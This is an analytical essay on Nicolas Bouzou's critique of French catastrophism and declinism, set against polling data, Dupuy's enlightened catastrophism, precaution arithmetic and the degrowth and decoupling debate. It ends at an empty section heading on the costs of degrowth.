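# Nicolas Bouzou's critique of the culture of fear and catastrophism

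## What Bouzou argues about fear, progress and decline

Nicolas Bouzou (born 1976) is a French economist, essayist and broadcaster. In a series of books since the mid-2010s, he has argued that the French, and Westerners more widely, fear technological change, ecological disaster and national decline more than the facts warrant, and that this fear is itself harmful. He calls this outlook catastrophism. His position has led to disputes over climate policy, artificial intelligence and degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less.

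Bouzou studied at Paris-Dauphine University and Sciences Po, and in 2006 he founded Asterès, a consultancy that writes economic studies for companies and trade federations. In April 2023, he told the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023), a parliamentary inquiry into lobbying by the ride-hailing company Uber, that the firm had seven employees and produced about forty studies a year. The public knows him mostly from the media. An author page at a Montreal think tank, IEDM's *Nicolas Bouzou*, lists a column in the weekly L'Express, commentary on Radio Classique and a weekly appearance on the news channel BFM TV. He also presides over the Rencontres de l'Avenir, an annual festival of ideas in Saint-Raphaël that draws about 12,000 people.

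Bouzou describes himself as a liberal, which in France means someone who supports markets and limits on the state. He told the Assemblée nationale that, as a liberal, he favours free enterprise, innovation and competition. He has called for lower public spending, fewer civil servants and lower taxes on companies and the wealthy.

### Catastrophism, declinism, techno-optimism

Catastrophism is the habit of treating disaster as the likely or certain outcome and judging present choices by it. Bouzou uses the word only as a criticism, and he is not the first French writer to do so. *L'apocalypse qui vient* (Lourme, 2013), a review of a 2012 book by the philosopher Michaël Fœssel, defined catastrophism as a tendency to organise decisions around what seems urgent in situations judged catastrophic. By that definition, a person can be a catastrophist about a real danger, because the fault lies in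 how he makes decisions. Bouzou mostly criticises people for a different fault, believing that things are worse than they are. Better statistics might correct that belief, but they would do little to change the habit that troubles Fœssel.

Declinism is the belief that one's country or civilisation is in lasting decline. In *Déclinisme et Nostalgie* (2021), the political scientists Antoine Bristielle and Tristan Guerra pair it with nostalgia and call the mixture a French cocktail. They treat declinism as a sentiment and examine who feels it and how it shows up in politics.

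Techno-optimism, finally, is the view that innovation, on balance and over time, solves more problems than it creates. Bouzou has to answer both critics who think new technology is dangerous and critics who think it is disappointing. The economist Frédéric Cherbonnier discusses the second group in *AI* (2025), a short article from the Toulouse School of Economics. He describes a long dispute over whether societies will always be able to innovate and benefit from technological revolutions, and he traces the pessimism mainly to the paradox that information technology posed for economists such as Robert Solow. A critique of fear does not answer these pessimists, because their view that computers have done less for growth than enthusiasts promised is not based on fear.

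### From "conservative progressivism" to the merchants of fear

The title of Bouzou's 2013 book, *On entend l'arbre tomber mais pas la forêt pousser* ("One hears the tree fall but not the forest grow"), already suggests his argument. *L'innovation sauvera le monde* ("Innovation will save the world", 2016) developed it into a programme. According to the publisher's description, Bouzou advocates "progressisme conservateur" (conservative progressivism), which combines economic reform with conservative values. The book starts from the upheaval under way. Many jobs are appearing and many are vanishing, salaried work is giving way to self-employment, and embryo selection is already a reality. A new world is replacing one that is collapsing, and the resulting anguish makes people more receptive to political extremes and to everyone who repeats that things were better before.

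Bouzou's remedy is to enter the new world while keeping the best of the old one. In the publisher's examples, children should learn computer code as well as Greek and Latin, and they may play augmented-reality games, but someone should also introduce them to Bach and Vivaldi. Society should accept the blended family but forbid parents to choose their baby's eye colour. Bouzou therefore doesn't support every invention, since this last rule would ban a technology for what it might do to people. Still, he is flexible about which traditions to keep. In a later book on love and the family, he defended medically assisted reproduction, same-sex marriage and what he regards as ethical surrogacy.

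The same description presents the programme as a way to avoid the collapse of "notre civilisation occidentale", which is an odd way to promote a book against fear. The wording is the publisher's, and blurbs exaggerate, but it suggests how hard it is to recommend anything urgently without invoking a disaster.

In *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* (2017), Bouzou applied the same reasoning to the fear that robots would abolish work. Two years later he wrote *Sagesse et folie du monde qui vient* ("Wisdom and folly of the coming world") with Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister. According to its subtitle, the book is about how to prepare ourselves and our children for that world, a theme that continues the educational side of the 2016 programme.

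Bouzou makes his argument most fully in *La civilisation de la peur* ("The civilisation of fear"), which XO published in February 2024, according to the biographical note in Kyiv Post's *Nicolas Bouzou*. A new edition followed President Macron's dissolution of the National Assembly that June. In presenting the new edition, Bouzou (2024) asks how anyone can keep confidence in France after the "désastre" of the dissolution. He grants that the picture is dark but urges readers to think about what to do next. He says it is time to fight "les marchands de peur" (the merchants of fear), whom he holds responsible.

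Bouzou's tone has changed since 2016, when he argued that fear was a natural response to a changing world and could be remedied by an anchor in culture and family. By 2024, he argued that some people were spreading fear.

### The premises

Put together, the presentation of the 2024 book and the earlier titles yield an argument with four parts:

- Living conditions have improved and can go on improving.
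- Media, social networks and defeatist intellectuals amplify bad news.
- Fear protects people when it is justified; when it is excessive and irrational, it breeds distrust and feeds populism.
- Confidence is therefore a condition of progress, because a society that cultivates fear forgets what it is capable of.

Along with his claim about improvement, Bouzou thinks it probable that by 2050 work will be less arduous, a large part of the population will live a hundred years in good health, and humanity will have slowed global warming. The forecasts about work and warming are modest. Less arduous work would continue a trend that few people dispute, and even a reader who is very worried about the climate could expect warming to slow, which is a weaker outcome than stopping it. The forecast about long lives is bolder. Anyone who turns a hundred in 2050 was born in 1950, so if Bouzou means that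 centenarians will by then be a large part of the population, he is forecasting an extraordinary fall in mortality among people already in their seventies. If he means that many people alive in 2050 will eventually reach a hundred, the forecast is easier to believe, but nobody will be able to check it in 2050.

The strongest language about amplification comes from the publisher's text for the new edition of Bouzou, which describes a negativity "savamment entretenue" (skilfully kept up) by the media, the networks and resentful intellectuals. This claim about intentions is harder to support than the image of the tree and the forest. News consists of events. A factory closes on a particular day, while a slow fall in child mortality has no date, so even an honest newsroom will report more trees falling than forests growing. This selection effect is enough for Bouzou's argument. Blaming resentful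 intellectuals makes the argument more heated and invites the obvious retort that few French economists have had more airtime than he has.

Bouzou's argument depends mostly on the distinction between justified and excessive fear. He concedes that fear can protect us, which puts him closer than his titles suggest to someone like Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the philosopher who defends fear of catastrophe as a means of preventing it. They disagree partly about which fears are justified. But judging whether a given fear of climate change or AI is excessive requires an independent estimate, at least a rough one, of the risk. Bouzou's general argument about fear can't supply that estimate. It has to come from climate science in one case and computer science in the other, and his conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate.

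Bouzou's own presentation addresses French citizens who reject the extremes and are anxious about what the dissolution has done to their country. He calls the dissolution a disaster and the picture dark, and he offers reasons for hope without telling them that their anxiety is irrational. He therefore seems to regard a widespread political fear as reasonable, and it is a fear of the same populism that fear allegedly feeds. The causation may well be circular, with frightened voters turning to populists, populists frightening other voters, and distrust growing on both sides. In that case, calming the public about technology or the climate would break the cycle at only one point, and perhaps not the most important one.

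Other French authors have made similar arguments but differ on the harm involved. In *Pourquoi pense-t-on que le monde va de plus en plus mal ?*, the political scientist Eddy Fougier (2025) calls pessimism a scourge for democracy, which is close to Bouzou's view. Jacques Lecomte (2023) tested the scientific validity of leading catastrophists' writings and, according to his publisher's summary, argues that false predictions of doom cause anxiety and discourage people from acting. The political effect and the discouragement could occur separately, since fear could push voters towards populists while making them more active, or make them passive without changing their votes. Evidence for either effect therefore does not automatically support Bouzou's argument.

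### Against declinism, for reform

Bouzou is hopeful about 2050 but harshly critical of how France is run. In 2015 he published *Pourquoi la lucidité habite à l'étranger* ("Why clear-sightedness lives abroad") and another book that demands an end to "démission démocratique" (democratic abdication). He supported Macron's labour-law reform in 2017, provided that the government combined it with a very large effort in vocational training. In 2019 he said that the hospitals of the future would need bold entrepreneurs to lead them rather than prudent managers.

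None of this contradicts his rejection of declinism, as long as he treats the country's troubles as the result of choices. Bouzou attributes them to bad policy, which a government can replace, rather than to a trajectory of decline, and he sees a population with the means to do better. He says the French have a revolutionary soul and yet maintain an "aversion au déclin" (aversion to decline). This most naturally means that the French dread decline so much that the dread hinders what they could do about it.

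The difference between Bouzou and the declinists is smaller than it sounds. Nicolas Baverez, an economist and historian, made his name in 2003 with *La France qui tombe* ("France is falling"), a clinical account of French decline. The Institut Diderot's introduction to *Mesures et démesures du modèle français* (Baverez, 2026) remarks that people readily class him among the declinists. Yet his 2024 book is called *Sursaut*, French for a sudden burst of effort, which suggests that he has not given up on the country. He and Bouzou may differ mainly on how to persuade people to accept reform. A clinical account of decline relies on shock, whereas Bouzou thinks that people reform when they believe it will improve things. The drawback of Bouzou's approach is that readers must be dissatisfied with the state and confident about the country at the same time, and a reader whom he convinces that things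 are going fairly well has less reason to put up with painful changes.

Confidence in France does not point to any particular reform either. In "La France ne va pas si mal que ça !", published in Bouzou's own weekly, *L'Express*, in October 2025, the historian Emile Chabal argued that the country was not doing so badly. He recommended rethinking the political institutions and dropping the Gaullist model of the authoritarian, all-knowing president. Bouzou's preference for a smaller state and lower taxes comes from his liberalism. It is compatible with his case against catastrophism but does not follow from it.

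### The Uber study and the crash of 2019

Critics can use two episodes against him personally. In July 2022 an international consortium of journalists began publishing the Uber files, 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017, and the public learned that Uber had paid Bouzou's firm, Asterès, 10,000 euros for a study. The following April he testified under oath to the Assemblée nationale, confirmed the sum, before tax, and handed over the contract and the invoice. Asterès had published the study in January 2016 under the title "Uber, an innovation in the service of growth". It explained the arrival of ride-hailing platforms as creative destruction, Joseph Schumpeter's term for new businesses displacing old ones, estimated the prospects for jobs, and proposed rules for the sector. Bouzou also presented it to members of parliament in Geneva, which he said was not lobbying.

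Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the documents, had told the same inquiry that the company carefully selected the data it gave to economists so that they would produce the results it had ordered. Bouzou replied that his study used only a few of Uber's figures, such as the number of drivers, and that he would debate any factual error and correct it if needed. He admitted that his firm cannot verify the data a client supplies. He also pointed to passages that went against Uber's interests. The study called for tighter regulation of platforms and an end to Uber's tax optimisation, and it would have let taxis keep their monopoly on street hailing. Readers in 2016 could see from its preamble that Uber France had paid for it, but not how much.

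The Assemblée nationale's rapporteur, Danielle Simonnet, raised the better objection, that Uber had chosen Bouzou partly because his liberal convictions already favoured its model. Bouzou himself had told the deputies that he was very much in favour of opening the market. If she was right, Uber didn't need to buy a conclusion, because it could pick an economist who already held it. Bouzou could still have been sincere, but readers have a reason to look at the funding whenever an expert defends a disruptive business. This has no bearing on whether the French are too afraid of the future, but it makes one part of the case against catastrophism awkward. The publisher attributes intellectuals' defeatism to resentment, and anyone who discounts an argument because of its author's motives will have to discount the Uber study too.

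Taxi drivers had feared ruin when the platforms arrived, and fights had broken out at airports and stations. At the 2023 hearing, Bouzou told the Assemblée nationale that the number of taxis had if anything grown since then, and that the market had roughly balanced. If that is right, the drivers' worst fear was excessive, as he says such fears usually are. But he was too optimistic when he then said that, to his knowledge, no country had banned Uber. Simonnet told him that this had happened, and he took note.

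In the other episode, Bouzou forecast a violent stock market crash for 2019 and called it almost certain, with a probability close to 100%. No crash came that year. The CAC 40, the main index of the Paris exchange, rose by about a quarter, and the steep fall of early 2020 followed a pandemic. One wrong forecast about share prices is weak evidence about living standards over thirty years, which change slowly and for other reasons. It is better evidence about his confidence. A careful forecaster almost never gives a dated market crash a probability near 100%, so readers may want to give less weight to the "probable" he attaches to 2050. The forecast was also a false alarm, and Bouzou is a regular commentator in the media that his publisher accuses of spreading false alarms.

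## Whether the French are too fearful, and whether fear prevents disasters

### The national mood

The French are among the most pessimistic people in the world about how their country is doing. Every month the polling company Ipsos asks adults in 30 countries whether their country is heading in the right direction or is on the wrong track. According to Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2025), only 8% of the French chose the right direction in October 2025, a ten-year low, against an average of 37%. *'On the wrong path'* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) reports that 92% of people in France thought their country was on the wrong track, as did 83% in the Netherlands, 77% in Germany and 72% in Sweden. In December, when Ipsos surveyed 24,656 adults, the average share choosing the right direction reached 41%, and Ipsos still ranked France as the most pessimistic country.

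The question does not mention fear. Someone who is furious with the government but not afraid will also say that the country is on the wrong track. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz attribute the French result to political instability, inflation and perceived crime.

A question about decline comes closer to Bouzou's subject. *Fractures françaises* (Teinturier, Gallard and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey of French divisions, asked 3,000 adults between 30 October and 3 November 2026 whether France was in decline. 89% said it was, one point below the record set the year before. Ipsos (2025) found that an average of 57% of people across 31 countries saw their own country in decline, so the belief is common elsewhere but more so in France. Of all respondents to the French survey, 62% thought the decline was reversible and 27% thought it was irreversible, down from 34% in 2024. If declinism means a belief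 in lasting decline, about a quarter of the French are declinists, and most of the others hold something like Bouzou's own view, that the country is doing badly but could recover.

The answers also depend on who governs. The share who said France was in decline fell from 86% in April 2016 to 69% in June 2017, just after Macron's election. In 2026, Teinturier and colleagues found that 38% of his party's supporters denied that France was in decline, compared with 2% of supporters of the far-right National Rally.

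People are much more content with their own lives. *Les Français et l'avenir* (2026), from the French economic research centre CEPREMAP, draws on ten years of quarterly surveys up to September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated their present lives about 6.5 on average and their own near future between 5.5 and 6. For the next generation in France, on a scale where 0 means much worse than today and 10 much better, the average was below 4, and 15% answered 0 or 1. The different scales mean that this average can't be compared directly with the other two. Still, people who are fairly satisfied today mostly expect the next generation to live worse.

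Bouzou's side can explain this gap by the news. People know their own lives first-hand but learn about the rest of France from the news, so if the news is too dark, they will be gloomier about the country than about themselves. That may be part of it, but the rating for the next generation also follows events fairly selectively. It peaked in June 2017, fell during the yellow-vest protests, barely moved during the pandemic lockdowns, rose a little for the Paris Olympics and has slid since 2022. CEPREMAP suggests that the heatwaves of summer 2026 lowered it further by making climate change tangible across the country. If so, people sensibly treated the lockdowns as temporary and the heat as a sign of what is coming.

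People in other countries also rate the past year as worse for their country than for themselves. Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, reports an Ipsos survey of 23,642 adults in 30 countries, taken in the autumn of 2025. On average, 66% said the year had been bad for their country, but only 50% said it had been bad for them and their families. France again stood out, with 85% saying the year had been bad for the country and only 41% expecting 2026 to be better, against an average of 71%.

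### Attitudes to AI

The French look much more ordinary in their attitudes to technology. In a poll reported by GZERO Media (2026) in June, the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful. Respondents in rich countries worried particularly about office and entry-level jobs, which suggests that their pessimism is related to what they could lose.

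Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, as well as Americans, in early 2025, found that no more than three in ten people in any of the 25 countries said they were mainly excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In France, 44% are neutral or undecided about AI's merits, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. French opinion has also moved toward Bouzou's more favorable view of AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of the French who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Bouzou's claim about national gloom therefore has much better support than his claim about technology.

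### Fearful and too fearful

Even where the French are the gloomiest people in the sample, that doesn't show they are too gloomy. A ranking compares them with other nations, not with the dangers they face, and the other nations could be too optimistic.

Some of the dangers are obvious. Fondation Jean-Jaurès' *Une France en colère, mais pas résignée* (2026) describes a parliament without a stable majority, which rejected the first part of the next year's budget on 4 November 2026. It also describes growing economic hardship and the lowest level of trust between people since the survey began. Gallup (2025) found that the share of adults who would like to leave France for good jumped from 11% to 27% in a single year, while Macron's approval fell to a record low of 28%. Because a culture of fear builds up slowly, a jump like that looks more like a reaction to a bad year.

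Experts share the public's worry about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that AI has overtaken climate change as experts' main concern in a yearly survey of risks by the insurer AXA. Experts can be wrong, and they see the same news coverage as everyone else. But because they share the fear, dismissing it as a mood requires an argument about the technology.

### Why alarming news spreads

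The sociologist Gérald Bronner gives the best support for Bouzou's view that people hear too much bad news. Masingue explains in *L'apocalypse, c'est maintenant ?*, a review of Bronner's 2021 book *Apocalypse cognitive*, that Bronner's argument starts from a market for ideas. The internet deregulated this market, so anyone can now offer ideas to everyone, and the quantity of information has doubled every two years since 2013. People's attention is still very limited, so suppliers compete for it, and platforms that earn money from every view have good reason to offer whatever attracts the eye.

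According to Bronner, nothing attracts attention like fear. Human brains evolved to notice any sign of danger, presumably because ignoring a predator was far riskier than fleeing from a harmless noise. Conflict draws attention for the same reason, and people pass on angry messages six or seven times as often as other messages. People also want a chaotic world to make sense, so they readily believe stories that select some facts, link them and sort the actors into good and bad. Journalists, academics and trade unionists used to filter such stories, but online, plausible claims often prevail over verifiable ones. Populists can then exploit the fear. Bronner cites a 1990 study by the psychologist Jeff Greenberg and his team, which found that fear can lead people to demand more authoritarian rule.

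This is close to Bouzou's claim that fear feeds populism, and it could be true even if the media mean no harm. Masingue points out that Bronner himself chose a title to startle people, then explained that he meant "apocalypse" in the Greek sense of a revelation.

His theory supports only part of Bouzou's case, though. Threats attract attention whether or not they are real, so the theory explains why people hear so many alarms but doesn't help identify the false ones. It also doesn't explain why the share of people who think their country is on the wrong track is 20 points lower in Sweden than in France, since Swedes have the same instincts and use the same phones.

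### Treating the catastrophe as fated

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has the opposite worry, that people do not fear enough. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, first published in 2002, Dupuy (2004) proposes "enlightened catastrophism", which means treating a future catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it.

Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, sets out the reasoning. Humanity can now destroy itself, either suddenly with its weapons or gradually by ruining the conditions it needs to survive. People have the evidence for this but fail to act on it because, as Dupuy puts it, "nous ne croyons pas à ce que nous savons" (we do not believe what we know). More information will not help, and neither will a probability, because people can keep assuming that a merely possible catastrophe won't happen. So Dupuy asks us to picture the catastrophe as a fixed point in the future,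 almost as something we remember, and to let our horror at it change what we do now. If enough people do this, the catastrophe will not happen, which is the purpose of forecasting it.

Fear has a role in this scheme because Dupuy adopts the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that a fear we deliberately imagine can reveal what we would not trade for anything.

The obvious difficulty is that a catastrophe somebody can prevent was never certain. Dupuy says we should act "comme si" (as if) disaster were fated, which makes the certainty a mental discipline. He has since refined the idea. Masset (2019), in *Entre sidération et déni des crises écologiques*, reports his complaint that the collapsologists, French writers who expect industrial civilisation to collapse, announce disaster too flatly. He would announce both the catastrophe, to deter, and its non-occurrence, to preserve hope. That is kinder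 to the audience, but it brings back the uncertainty he wanted to remove, and people who can hope the disaster won't happen may go back to not believing in it.

Belief may not be enough to make people act. Defilippi observes that the gap between knowing and acting also has material causes. However frightened its members are, a society that runs on fossil fuels needs years of investment and the cooperation of many groups to switch to other energy sources.

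Defilippi's example of enlightened catastrophism is the Doomsday Clock. Since 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to the end of civilisation, represented by midnight. The artist who drew the clock set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right to her. The Bulletin moved the hands to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, back to seventeen minutes in 1991, and forward to 100 seconds in January 2020.

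The Doomsday Clock has never reached midnight. Bouzou could count that as more than seventy years of false alarm and Dupuy as just as many years of success, since the absence of nuclear war fits both readings. Dupuy's method always has this problem, because a successful warning prevents the event that would have proved it right. The public may then trust the next warning less. To tell success from false alarm, one would have to find out who changed course because of the warning and what would have happened otherwise. Historians can sometimes do that for a treaty, but it is nearly impossible for a picture on a magazine cover.

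### Whether frightened people act

Dupuy's argument also depends on frightened people doing something useful, and Masset gathers evidence that they sometimes do. The political scientist Luc Semal spent several years studying degrowth activists and Transition Towns, local groups that prepare for life with less oil. He found that many young activists expected a collapse in their own lifetime and that this fear moved them to act. George Marcus, who studies emotion in politics, argues that anxiety makes voters break with habit, look for information and compare the candidates' programmes. He thinks they are more rational when worried than when calm.

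Semal's fieldwork has a selection problem, because people paralysed by fear would not have come to the meetings. Marcus's voters only looked up information, which is a smaller step than changing how they live. Neither finding shows how many people a warning moves to act for each one it paralyses.

Masset accepts that fear can lead to either action or apathy. She says action is more likely when speakers are honest about the diagnosis, let people express and share their fear, and suggest things to do. A warning that convinces people that nothing they do matters can leave them apathetic. Health campaigners give people something to do when they print a helpline number beside a photograph of a diseased lung. Jacques Lecomte's claim that false predictions of doom discourage people is therefore likely to be true of some warnings and audiences, and Bouzou would need to specify which.

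### Politics under threat of the end

Michaël Fœssel's criticism of how catastrophists make decisions would hold even if fear reliably made people act. As Lourme explains the argument, once the end is certain, the future determines what must be done in the present. Citizens can choose only between survival and extinction, or between experts who know and people who talk irresponsibly. Since nobody chooses extinction, citizens lack the real alternatives that democratic decisions require. Fœssel also thinks that a politics of survival can only preserve what exists, when it ought to build something new. Defilippi, though sympathetic to Dupuy, ends with a related worry about "despotic" catastrophism, in which governments sacrifice individual freedoms for the survival of humanity.

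Semal's fieldwork offers a partial answer. Masset recounts how residents of the English town of Totnes, while planning for life on much less energy, had to decide where their alcohol would come from. They could replant orchards for cider and wait years for fruit, sow cereals and have beer sooner, or keep the land for food and firewood. The expected shortage meant they couldn't carry on as before, but they still debated what to do instead. Fœssel's objection has more force, however, when the decisions are made by a national government with emergency powers rather than a town.

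It also applies to some optimists. A reformer who tells voters to accept his programme or watch their civilisation collapse, as the publisher of Bouzou's 2016 book nearly did, leaves them as little choice as an environmentalist who predicts catastrophe. Masset suspects that Margaret Thatcher's slogan "there is no alternative" has done more than catastrophism to make people passive.

### Precaution and the unknown probability

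French law is more moderate than Dupuy. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay proportionate measures against serious harm. The principle entered French environmental law in 1995, and in 2005 parliament gave it constitutional rank through the Charter of the Environment. When damage to the environment is scientifically uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, Article 5 of the Charter requires public authorities to assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures. It does not require them to assume that the worst will happen, or to ban everything that has not been proved safe.

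Bronner (2014) objects to the outlook behind such rules. According to the publisher's description, his *La planète des hommes* attacks an ideology of "précaution mortifère" (deadly precaution) and warns that Jonas's followers could make a mistake fatal to humanity by trying to control our every action. Article 5 requires much less control than that. But precaution has a drawback that its defenders can overlook, since a society that refuses a technology also gives up whatever protection it would have brought.

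Suppose a technology has a 1% probability of causing a harm of 1,000 units, and a measure costing 3 units would halve that harm. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is 10 without the measure and 5 with it. The measure saves 5 on average and costs 3, so it is worth taking. In 99 cases out of 100, the harm would not have happened anyway, and critics will correctly say that the authorities spent money on a disaster that was not going to happen, but the decision was still right given what anyone knew at the time.

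Whether the measure is worthwhile depends on the probability of the disaster. It breaks even at 0.6%, because half of 1,000, multiplied by 0.006, is 3. At 0.1% it saves only 0.5 and is a waste, while at 5% it saves 25 and is well worth its cost. If it also delays an invention worth 5, its real cost is 8 and it breaks even at 1.6%, so at 1% the authorities should not adopt it. Bronner and Bouzou can reasonably insist on that calculation.

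Anyone who follows Dupuy's rule literally and treats the harm as certain will pay up to 500 for the measure, a hundred times what it is worth if the probability is 1%. Dupuy could reply that people who hear "1%" act as if they had heard "zero", and that his exaggeration corrects for this. It may, but deciding how much correction is enough still requires knowing the true probability.

Insurers can count past house fires, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the years without one are only weak evidence of how likely it is. Suppose the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947. The chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 0.99 to the power of 79, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 92%. Seventy-nine years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower estimate by only about two to one, although the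 estimates differ tenfold and, in the example above, would lead to opposite decisions.

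## Degrowth, collapse and climate change

Climate change is easier to judge than the risk of nuclear war, because it is already happening and scientists measure it every year. When Bouzou says that humanity will probably have slowed warming by 2050, he takes for granted that the planet is warming, that this is bad and that people can do something about it.

The title of his 2016 book, *L'innovation sauvera le monde*, and his support for free enterprise suggest that he expects innovation to slow warming. In the forecast itself, he does not name a technology, say how fast emissions should fall or estimate what degrowth would cost. Le Cercle des économistes, an association of French economists, has argued for a similar position in more detail. It accepts that climate change is urgent but defends sustainable growth. It regards degrowth as an attack on the principles of Western societies, and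 cites a statement by young engineers who reject green growth and criticise technical progress as a whole.

### Innovation needs a push

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on innovation and growth, has made the most rigorous case for this position. Much economic research on climate policy treats innovation as exogenous, meaning unaffected by government policy. In a 2023 interview with CEPR, a network of economists, Aghion argued that climate policy can influence innovation.

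*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), which he wrote with Daron Acemoglu and two other economists, explains how. In their model, firms can produce with clean or dirty technology, and researchers work on whichever promises more profit. At first that is dirty technology, which has a larger market and decades of improvements behind it. Each improvement makes it more attractive, so without intervention the gap widens and the economy ends in environmental disaster. A carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean research reverses the incentive. Once clean technology has caught up, researchers choose it because it is more profitable, and the government can eventually withdraw its support. Delay makes the switch more expensive because the gap keeps growing.

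In this account, as the French review La Vie des idées (2026) describes it, innovation is the source of both growth and greener production, so the two should go together, though growth isn't strictly a condition of the transition.

This supports Bouzou's title only with a large qualification. In the model, innovation left to the market makes things worse, and the remedy is a new tax and public spending, which is awkward for a liberal who wants less of both. The result also depends on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. Wind farms can do much of what coal plants do, but cement and long-haul flights are harder to replace. If clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, government support has to be permanent. If they are complements, so that using more of one requires more of the other, only ending growth averts disaster. The model therefore does not rule out the degrowth position,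 and engineers have to determine which case applies to each industry.

### Parrique's definition and his doubts about innovation

Timothée Parrique, an economist at the University of Lausanne, is a leading French defender of degrowth. In *Réponse aux économistes qui détestent la décroissance*, Parrique (2023) defines it as a democratically planned reduction in production and consumption to lighten the ecological footprint, with social justice and well-being in mind. He compares it to a diet. GDP would probably fall, but he measures success in tonnes of carbon and numbers of species rather than in euros. For transport, he would first avoid some journeys, then shift others from plane to train, and finally improve the vehicles people still need.

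Parrique has written dozens of replies to critics, including Paul Krugman, Christian Gollier and the former prime minister Gabriel Attal. No reply naming Bouzou has been found, so Parrique's arguments here answer a position that Bouzou shares with others.

Parrique (2026), in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, doubts that innovation will become green fast enough. Inventors also produce deep-sea mining equipment and giant trawlers. Clean technologies would have to emerge faster than new polluting ones and replace the old equipment, but in practice people often use both. Aghion could accept most of this, since it is his reason for steering research. He and Parrique disagree about whether steering can work in time.

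### The arithmetic of decoupling

Decoupling means that output grows while environmental damage grows more slowly (relative decoupling) or falls (absolute decoupling). By definition, carbon emissions equal output multiplied by carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output.

If output grows by 1.5% a year and emissions per unit of output fall by 4%, total emissions fall by about 2.6% a year (1.015 × 0.96 = 0.974). With the same growth, a 5% annual fall in total emissions would require emissions per unit of output to fall by about 6.4% (0.95 ÷ 1.015 = 0.936).

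| Output per year | Intensity per year | Emissions per year | Emissions after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5% | −4% | −2.6% | −23% |
| +1.5% | −6.4% | −5% | −40% |
| 0% | −4% | −4% | −34% |
| −1% | −4% | −5% | −40% |

The second and fourth rows show the same result. Technology improves more than 50% faster than before in the second row, while in the fourth it improves at the old pace and output shrinks, leaving the economy after ten years about 22% smaller than it would have been with growth. Both sides can accept this table, but it doesn't settle whether growth itself affects intensity, for instance because a prosperous country replaces its boilers and cars sooner.

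Actual rates are lower than most of these. High-income countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 0.8% a year over the past decade, according to a 2026 preprint that Parrique (2026) examines at length in *A response to the Financial Times*. France has done better in some years. Citepa, which compiles the national inventory, recorded a 1.8% fall in greenhouse gas emissions on French territory in 2024, after a much steeper fall in 2023. But the inventory leaves out emissions from making imported goods abroad, which account for roughly half of the emissions behind French consumption. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, and the Global Carbon Project projected that fossil carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 1.1% in 2025, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes.

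In the preprint's comparison, keeping warming to 1.5°C would take global emissions cuts of about 8% a year, ten times faster than those of the rich countries. If world output grows by 3% a year, intensity would have to fall by almost 11% a year, while the 2025 figures imply a fall of about 2%. With intensity falling by 2%, even stopping growth would not be enough. Output would have to shrink by about 6% every year, which no democracy is likely to vote for.

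The European Union's 2030 target, a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels, is a less extreme case. Parrique and a co-author calculated in 2024 that the EU could meet it while growing by 2% a year if carbon efficiency improved two to four times as fast as in the 2010s. At the 2010s pace, GDP would have to shrink by 2% a year.

Bouzou's forecast for 2050 could come true even if governments miss all these targets and the damage is much worse than they have promised to allow. Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so it slows when annual emissions fall but doesn't stop until they are close to zero.

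### Too slow, too partial and too small

The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch argued for green growth in June 2026. He wrote that growth had long since decoupled from pollution and material use in more and more countries, and he credited regulation and the boom in solar power and batteries. Parrique replied by examining the preprint Burn-Murdoch had cited, which tracks nine environmental pressures from 1960 to 2023.

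Parrique argues that the decoupling is partial as well as slow. Five of the nine pressures fell in high-income countries, but material use, energy and nitrogen show no clear absolute decline. People in those countries each use about 24 tonnes of materials a year, compared with the preprint's sustainable range of 8 to 14. Some of the declines are also less impressive than they look. Rich countries use less farmland partly because they import more food, and the catch of wild fish fell as farmed fish replaced it. Parrique accepts one unqualified success, the fall in sulphur dioxide, which he attributes to cheap filters and easily enforced rules.

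Parrique's examples of individual countries are just as discouraging. Romania cut its territorial emissions by 75% between 1990 and 2023, but he notes that its carbon footprint per person, which counts imports, rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 in 2023. Ireland's emissions in 2023 were about the same as in 1995. Successes in a few countries have not been enough to reduce the pressure on the planet as a whole. A 2025 study in *Nature* estimated that the median overshoot of planetary boundaries, the limits within which scientists consider the Earth stable, rose from 75% in 2000 to 96% in 2022.

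This evidence is strong against anyone who says the problem has been solved, but weaker against Aghion, who predicts the effects of a policy that most of the world has barely tried. Parrique also cites a finding that 60% of all reductions in fossil emissions since 1820 came during recessions. For most of that period no government was trying to cut carbon, so recessions were almost the only thing that could reduce emissions. The finding is therefore little evidence of what carbon taxes and cheap solar panels can do now.

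His better argument concerns what he calls a carbon bias. A country can lower its carbon intensity with a one-time switch from coal to solar power, but it can't keep building houses with ever less material. If he is right, green growth may succeed on climate, the danger Bouzou mentions, and still fail on land, minerals and wildlife, which Bouzou doesn't mention.

### What degrowth would cost

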